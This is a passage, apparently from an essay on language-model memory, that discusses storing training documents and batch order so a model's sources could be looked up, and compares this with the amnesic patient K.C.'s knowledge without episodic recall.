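Lampinen and colleagues' oracle could return training episodes because the researchers had kept the training documents and made them retrievable. Developers could do the same for a large language model. Yamanaka and colleagues cite a single drive that holds 245.76 TB, about four times the estimated size of the training text in the Llama example. The main difficulties would be searching the text well and having permission to keep and show it. Developers would also need to save the order of the batches to recover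 when a document appeared in training.

With such a store, a user could ask about the melons and get the original post, its address and its place in the training run. This would be more reliable than teaching the model document titles during training, because the software would look up the source rather than rely on the model to reproduce it. But finding the post would not show that the model learned algebra from it. If developers later disconnected the store, the model could still solve the equation but would lose access to the post's details, much as K.C. knew about his parents' cottage without remembering a visit.
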